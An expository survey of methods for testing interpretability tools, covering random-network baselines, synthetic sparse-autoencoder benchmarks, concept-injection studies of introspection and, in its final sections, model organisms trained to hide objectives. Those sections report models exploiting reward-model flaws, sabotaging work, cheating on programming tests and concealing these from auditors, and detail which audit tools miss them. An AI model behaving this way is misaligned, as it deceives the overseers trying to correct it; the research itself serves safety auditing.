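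All the methods in the study passed the basic test, including Guided Backprop, because every method's maps changed to some degree. If any change counts as a pass, the test will reject almost nothing, so it needs a threshold, which depends on the measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and an HOG similarity of about 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests explanations of a medical image classifier. After full randomisation, the rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between the most important tenths of the two maps was 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity stayed at 0.963, and by that measure alone the explanations would seem to fail. It could not detect the change because it is high for any two smooth maps without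 negative values.

An experimenter should therefore find out what score unrelated maps get, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and use more than one measure. If a method produces nearly the same map for a fully random network as for the original network, it cannot help anyone debug the original network on that task. Passing the test is much less informative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such explanations, calls both of the original tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless in practice.

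### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers studying language models have moved from marking inputs to reading activations, often with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features out of many. For example, one feature might be active on words about economic development. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe, so researchers use a language model to describe each one from examples and then score the description automatically. They have treated high scores as evidence that an SAE found concepts the original network had learned.

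Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether random models would get lower scores. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
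| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except those that turn tokens (words or parts of words) into vectors and back |
| Re-randomised throughout | All weights, drawn with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token appears, with the other weights as trained |

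The team trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text, sampled 100 of its features, and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature. In the main scoring method, called *fuzzing*, Llama is given a description and some passages with marked words, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control was near chance. Measures of how accurately the SAE reproduced the activations were also more similar between trained and random models than between either and the control. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens did not change the overall result. The scores separated trained from random models better at the smallest sizes, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer models had found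 a clear difference.

The features themselves differed between the random and trained models. In one random model, a feature in layer 20 became active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark. Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Many features of random models responded to just one token or a handful. Such features are easy to score well on, because a scorer only has to recognise the word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in the random models but increased in later layers of the trained models, and some of the trained models' features covered many words and still had accurate descriptions.

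A random transformer therefore still carries information about the text. It gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, and random weights scramble that vector without erasing it. If the text is a mixture of many rare components, multiplying it by a random matrix leaves a mixture of the same components, which an SAE can still separate. The control scored near chance because it broke the link between a word and its vector. The SAEs on random models may have worked correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat their scores as evidence of learning. The same problem arose with the resting brain scans at Oulu, where data assumed to contain no signal had a real one from a vein.

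Heap and colleagues recommend running random baselines routinely and developing measures of how abstract a feature is. Their measure of spread is a first attempt, and they tested only one family of models. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and they cite work on models trained to play chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. One possible reason is that useful concepts in chess don't correspond to single rare tokens, as they often do in language.

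Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as trained and randomised parts of the SAE. Each SAE feature has a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and a rule for when it becomes active. The team froze either the directions or most of the rule at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they report these scores:

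| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with slightly movable directions is less random than it sounds, because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Even so, differences this small make a good score on these measures weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and most of the SAEs recovered few of those features.

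### Findings as hypotheses

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported that some voxels responded to the photographs, because it had not corrected for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system with no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. It lists examples from saliency maps, probes, SAEs and other methods.

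The paper proposes treating each interpretability finding as a hypothesis to test against random networks. The experimenter chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. They then randomise the network B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100. This test measures what training added, because it randomises the network and keeps the labels. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomise the labels instead.

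*Dead Salmons* tried the test with probes on two language models, using 100 random versions of each:

| Model and task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, whether a film review is positive | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
| BERT, parts of speech | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Pythia-160m, latitude and longitude of named places | Every layer far better | Last layers clearly better |

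The result in the first row is consistent with BERT's activations containing information about sentiment. Even a random BERT preserves information about which words a review contains, so a probe can learn that "awful" predicts a negative review. The high accuracy is real, but it isn't evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

For place names, the experimenters randomised the middle of the network and kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, a figure that is large mainly because the random networks differed so little from one another.

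The choice of random network determines what the test can show. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the Pythia test, measures what the later layers add, while randomising everything measures what training as a whole added. Other options are to randomise a single block, rotate the activations at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. How the random weights are drawn can also matter. In the study by Heap and colleagues, models re-randomised to match the size of the trained weights were closer to the trained model than the true starting weights were. Most of these comparisons take little compute because the language model doesn't need retraining, though an SAE would need to be retrained for each random version.

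The paper calls this test a low bar, because an explanation can fit the trained network better than any random one and still be one of several that fit it equally well. Its example is a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off B leaves every output correct, so a researcher might conclude that the network works through A. Switching off A instead would suggest that it works through B. Comparing the trained network with random ones cannot resolve this conflict. Forcing either unit to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units affect the output.

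## Networks and activations with known contents

Tests on random networks can reveal a method's false positives, but they can't show whether it finds what a trained network contains, because nobody has a list of those contents. Researchers can get such a list by supplying the contents themselves. They can write a program into a network's weights, generate artificial activations from features they have chosen, or add a known pattern to the activations of a running model.

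### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in current language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both read from a vector called the *residual stream* and add their results to it.

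Take a program that calculates, at each position, what share of the letters so far are x. For "axbx" it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. It has three steps:

1. Mark each letter 1 if it is an x and 0 if it is not.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

Step 1 processes each letter separately, so an MLP can do it. Steps 2 and 3 combine information across positions, so they become an attention head. Step 2 determines which positions the head attends to, and step 3 determines what it averages. The head uses the marks that the MLP produces, but attention comes before the MLP within a layer, so the program takes two layers. It uses only the MLP in layer 1 and the attention in layer 2.

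The working components and the connections between them form a *circuit*. Circuit-finding methods score each component's importance, for example by replacing its output with the one it produces on a different input and measuring how much the network's answer changes. Suppose a method scores the two working components 0.9 and 0.4 and the two idle ones 0.6 and 0.1. A common measure of success, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of working–idle pairs in which the working component has the higher score. In this example, it does in three of the four pairs, so the area is 0.75. Random scoring would give an area of 0.5 on average.

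Compiled networks have unusually simple weights, which can make this test too easy. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to translate compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its outputs behaved the same as the original programs. They attribute this success to the simplicity of the compiled weights, so it is weak evidence that the method would work on networks that learned a task from data.

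*InterpBench* (2024) made the test more natural by training networks to implement a known circuit. The training method copies activations between runs. In the example above, the experimenter could run the network on "aaaa" but copy in the marks from a run on "xxxx". The program would then output 1 at every position, and training pushes the network to do the same. Training also enforces that copying the output of an idle component changes nothing. The benchmark has 85 networks based on compiled programs, plus a network with only six layers and vectors of length 64 that implements a simplified version of a circuit researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model.

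These networks are now mainly of historical interest. They are tiny, and *Tracr* describes it as unlikely that anyone would ever compile a full language model. They also can't directly test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because that requires a list of features rather than a circuit.

### Activations made from chosen features

SAEs rest on the assumption that an activation vector is a sum of a few features out of many, each with its own direction. An experimenter can generate data for which this is true:

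x = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ + ε

Here x is the activation vector, fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is that feature's strength (zero for most features), and ε is noise. Features outnumber dimensions, so their directions must overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. The two main studies leave out the noise term because overlapping features already interfere with one another.

The SAE learns its own directions, dⱼ. The recovery of a true feature is its cosine similarity to the closest of them:

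recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ (fᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

A value of 1 means that the SAE found the direction exactly. With real language models nobody can calculate this, so researchers often rely on explained variance, which measures how well the SAE's reconstruction x̂ matches x:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs its data well also recovers the true features. The true features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. By chance, the closest of 3,200 random directions would have a similarity of only about a third to any given feature.

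They tried four SAE designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number kept can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka requires the first few features to reconstruct the input without the rest.

| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some common and some rare |
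|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic version, which had both common and rare features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. In the other version, the three designs that recovered almost nothing still explained about 67%. The reconstruction scores alone gave no reason to suspect a failure.

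Feature frequencies help to explain the gap. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE that learns only those can reconstruct much of the data. The SAEs did recover almost exclusively the common features. When all features are equally common, the likely explanation is that the SAE can choose a new set of about 20 directions for every vector, and in 100 dimensions many sets of wrong directions will add up to something close to that vector.

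### A larger test with related features

Real concepts are not independent of one another. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features belong to family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", which implies "animal". Features with the same parent exclude each other, so an example cannot be both a dog and a bird.

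Five SAE designs were trained on 200 million samples each, and every SAE feature was treated as a detector for the true feature it matched best. The detectors were scored by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that are detected. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The classifiers serve as a positive control because their score shows that the activations contain the information the SAEs missed.

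The benchmark also reproduced several patterns already seen in SAEs trained on language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs found the best features despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one after another, had the best reconstruction but found poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved and its features got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data.

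Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. Its features are directions by construction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. The SAEs still fell short, which weakens the common defence that real models may not store concepts as directions.

### Whether the synthetic test is fair

The lower-bound argument works only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations. One reason to doubt this is that the SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* have 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, so they can't recover every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs trained on language models also have fewer features than the model does. An SAE with too few features tends to blend several true features into one of its own, and they regard this blending as the problem to solve. Their reply seems reasonable, although nobody knows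 how many features a language model has.

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs enough capacity but made the features independent. Their features are also very crowded, which makes it less clear that more realistic data would only be harder, as they argue. A typical feature has a similarity of about 0.35 to its closest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would produce a similarity of only 0.15. Still, TopK recovered nearly every feature when all were equally common, so that version of the task was possible and the other designs failed because of their own limitations. The version with rare features is harder to judge, because the rarest appear about once in 300,000 samples.

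When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 between true and learned features at 20 active features. Matryoshka did worst, at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first among their five designs, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so a ranking from one synthetic study is weak grounds for choosing a design.

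Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the trees. Some concepts may not be single directions, and real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate. They recommend using the benchmark for quick diagnosis and then testing on real models.

### Partly random SAEs on real activations

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues had no true features to compare with, so they used the partly random SAEs described earlier as controls. The averages they report combine the best control for each measure, which hides differences between the controls. These are the scores for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

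| SAE | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from the best feature | Predicting it from the best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Activation rule mostly frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing test changes one fact about a subject and checks that the others stay the same. For example, the experimenter replaces some of the SAE's features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit changes only the country, the model says that Paris is in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

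No control matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three model layers and two designs, training gave a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 of 30 for prediction from the best feature, and in 20 of 30 for editing. So training improves SAEs, but only slightly on some measures.

The control with nearly frozen directions did best overall. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of lining up closely with a feature chosen in advance. But each direction can turn up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting point, so the control may have partly learned real features. When the team raised the required similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

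On Llama 3 8B, a control JumpReLU SAE with frozen directions explained none of the variance and predicted concepts at the chance rate of 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version, so most of that editing score can be achieved without a working SAE.

TopK's success on synthetic data did not carry over to these measures, where its partly random versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its advantage was an artefact of the simple setting. That goes further than the evidence, because measures that barely distinguish random from trained SAEs cannot show whether TopK found the real features. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and they recommend training the three controls alongside any new design.

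Synthetic features can also test the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses *SynthSAEBench* to construct a perfect SAE, which has the true directions and activations. It adds three damaged SAEs, two with random weights and one with its directions shuffled. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect SAE highest and the damaged ones lowest.

Researchers can also use a real trained network whose relevant inputs are known. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studies a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. The standard analysis found five stable families of concepts in the SAE's features. The study then altered features and compared the effect on the forecast with that of altering random features. Only one family, which describes how an option's strike price relates to the market price, clearly had a larger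 effect than the random features. The SAE also encoded other known quantities, such as the current price of the options' underlying asset, but the study found no evidence that the network's forecasts depended on them.

### Planting a concept in a running model

An experimenter can also plant a known state in an ordinary language model while it runs, then ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method, called *concept injection*, on Anthropic's Claude models, in experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. The method tests the model's own reports, which are otherwise hard to check because a model can invent a plausible account of its internal states.

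To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a vector v, which the experimenter adds to the residual stream h at one layer:

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject thoughts into the model and asks whether it detects one, and if so, what it is about. To succeed, the model had to report an injection, identify the concept and remain coherent. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have noticed its own odd output and drawn the conclusion from that.

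At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. It usually failed to report weak injections. Strong injections made it talk about the concept without recognising that it had been injected. Sometimes the concept affected the wording of a denial. With "ocean" injected, a model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

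An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), however, injections shifted small models towards "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater as when it was whether the model detected an injection. The shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999, so a "yes" from those models was no evidence of detection.

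### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models reported injections far more often than they named the right concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess. As further support, they found that making the model output the injected word before the question improved its naming of the concept much more than its detection of the injection.

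They also used control questions that were more like the real one than Lindsey's were. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, it reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of those answers. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so it may have been responding to the style of the question there.

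*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models that accept images. Only Gemma 3 27B named concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind (31.3% against 3.3%, counting exact matches). The team chose the injection layer and strength using 50 concepts, then tested 100 others. Success fell only slightly, from 38% to 33%. The table shows the main results so far.

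| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |

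The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different concepts, strengths and scoring rules. For example, Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their rates. The numbers of controls were also too small to rule out a fair number of false alarms, since 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

The results also depend heavily on the conditions. Every Gemma injection in the table used a plain grey image. When the image showed an unrelated object, the success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. A stronger injection often made Gemma report the concept as something it saw. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma still reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple. Lindsey found a similar dependence with Opus 4.1, which said yes in 20% of trials without an injection when asked only whether it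 was experiencing anything unusual. A low false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

### What the reports are sensitive to

In Lindsey's design, every injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model could succeed by detecting either the injection or the unusual state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, which makes the model's state unusual without an injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the original test, but they often reported an injection in this condition too. When the answer options included a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell it from an injection. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

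Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They argue that passing the original test doesn't establish that models can introspect, though they don't claim that models can't. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internally caused anomaly is itself a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into words. The disagreement is partly about how to define introspection. Singh's result still matters to anyone who wants to use such reports as a measurement, because the prompt could have caused a report of an injection.

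Evidence about how models detect injections counts against the simplest explanations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a group of features that promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many other features, which suppress this group. When the researchers restored the group to its normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The version of Gemma without assistant training could not detect injections. It reported one about 40% of the time whether or not one had occurred.

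The same study suggests that low success rates may understate what a model can detect. The researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, on the theory that training to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. At a moderate strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained a single vector to improve the reports, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not in its training data, with no false alarms.

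A model that reports nothing may therefore have noticed nothing, or it may have noticed and not said so. The test itself may also be too insensitive. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) checks for this by including a model trained to detect injections, which a sound test must recognise as able to do so. It measures performance with

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A model that cannot tell injections from controls scores zero. The trained model scored 5.15 on new concepts, equivalent to catching 99.5% of injections with 0.5% false alarms. A score near zero from another model on the same test is then unlikely to be the fault of the scoring.

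## Language models trained to hide a known behaviour

If an audit of a new language model finds no hidden aims, the model may have none, or the audit may have missed them. Auditing more ordinary models would not settle the matter, because nobody knows what aims those models have. Researchers therefore train a chosen behaviour into a model and test whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. A model organism can test a whole audit, including the auditor's judgement, while injected concepts and synthetic activations test single methods.

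### A game with a hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). They planted an objective that could arise in ordinary training. Developers often train a chat model by having a second model, called the reward model, score its answers, and the chat model learns to produce answers that score well. Reward models have flaws, and a chat model could learn to exploit them instead of being helpful.

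The team trained their model on invented documents about such flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. To check that they had planted a general objective and not just a set of habits, they tested the model on flaws that appeared in the documents but not in the later training, and it exploited those too. The team also trained the model not to reveal the objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, much as LIGO's analysts worked without knowing about blind injections. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways and examining its features with a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. This suggests that access mattered, though four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill.

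People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were again crucial to solving the game. Both rates may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had also used the game to develop them.

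### Planting 14 behaviours in 56 models

Testing a method on one planted objective shows little about how it would do on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

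They planted each behaviour in two ways, and trained the resulting models in two ways not to confess it:

| Stage | Method | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Demonstrations | 3,000 conversations generated to show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones |
| Planting | Synthetic documents | 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour |
| Concealment | Imitation | Interrogations of the model, with any confession edited out of its answers |
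| Concealment | Contrast (a technique called KTO) | The edited answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones |

Each behaviour therefore has four models, which makes 56 in all.

To check that the models had learned the planted behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour and had another language model score the responses. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, even after the concealment training. They report that models trained on demonstrations at first confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51%. Contrast training, used to teach concealment, cut these rates to about 1% and 2%.

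The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and the run counted as a success if a separate model judged that any of the ten matched the planted one. The team tested 13 set-ups, running each one 16 times on every target, for a total of 896 runs per set-up. The scoring is generous because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. It measures how often the agent finds the planted behaviour, but not how often it reports behaviours the target doesn't have.

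### What the agent found

The most useful tools make the target write something other than a normal reply. With *text completion*, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. With *user sampling*, it writes the user's side of the conversation. With *prefilling*, the agent supplies the first words of the target's answer. Each tool has a simple version and a batch version, where a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once.

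| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Simple versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

These averages cover four kinds of model with very different success rates. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and imitation, but in only 22.2% on models trained with demonstrations and contrast. With batched text completion, it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of document-trained model. On the hardest kind, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

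The likely reason is that text completion prompts a model to produce text like its training material, and these models had trained on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. Much of the 58.0% may therefore reflect how well the tool recovers training documents. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar difference for a method that compares a model's weights with those of the original model. The method greatly improved detection on document-trained models but barely improved it on demonstration-trained ones.

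Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had helped in the game of Marks and colleagues, gave little benefit on any kind of model. The main exception was a document-trained model that argued against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With an SAE it succeeded in eight, because features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 15 runs with batched text completion and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The team had tuned its tools on 12 models, including this one, so these results may overstate how well all the tools work.

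### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without the agent. They gave the tool's outputs to a judge that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the outputs were strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped the agent, or even made it perform worse. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

In two thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, the agent never used it. On the behaviours that the batch version reliably brought out, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the simple version.

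A tool can also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. An agent that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as an agent with chat alone. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the chat-only agent, but it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Honesty steering often made targets admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

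In other runs the agent saw good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a clue to this behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A judge that already knows the answer can see the connection more easily than an auditor that has to think of it.

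A tool's score without an agent therefore overestimates audit success. Its score with an agent depends on which agent is used, and a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence.

### Including innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an audit flags a model that has none. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included negative controls in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign versions and asked a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits to audit all five.

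An automated tool first generated about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher then had two hours, and correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs and which were benign. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated tool's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The tool had nearly always flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but that evidence was lost when its last step averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The benign models also made the saboteurs harder to distinguish because they misbehaved more than the released Claude models do. One benign model gave a plainly false report when acting as a monitor. All three saboteurs would have stood out against a released model, so the automated audit failed partly because of the choice of control.

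### Traces that make detection too easy

Training a behaviour into a model can leave marks that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 published model organisms. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random texts and calculated

δ = E[h′ − h]

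where h is the original model's activation near the start of a text, h′ is the trained model's activation at the same place, and E is the average over all the texts.

The texts were unrelated to the planted behaviour, but δ often revealed it. In one test, the team added δ to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model began describing a way to bake cakes. An AI agent that had this information and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without this information identified the subject for only 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

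Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so a model can lower its training error by representing that subject all the time. In support of this, removing the trace made models worse at predicting their training documents and, for two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training left few or no traces. Interpretability tools that succeed on narrowly trained models may therefore have much less to detect in a normal one.

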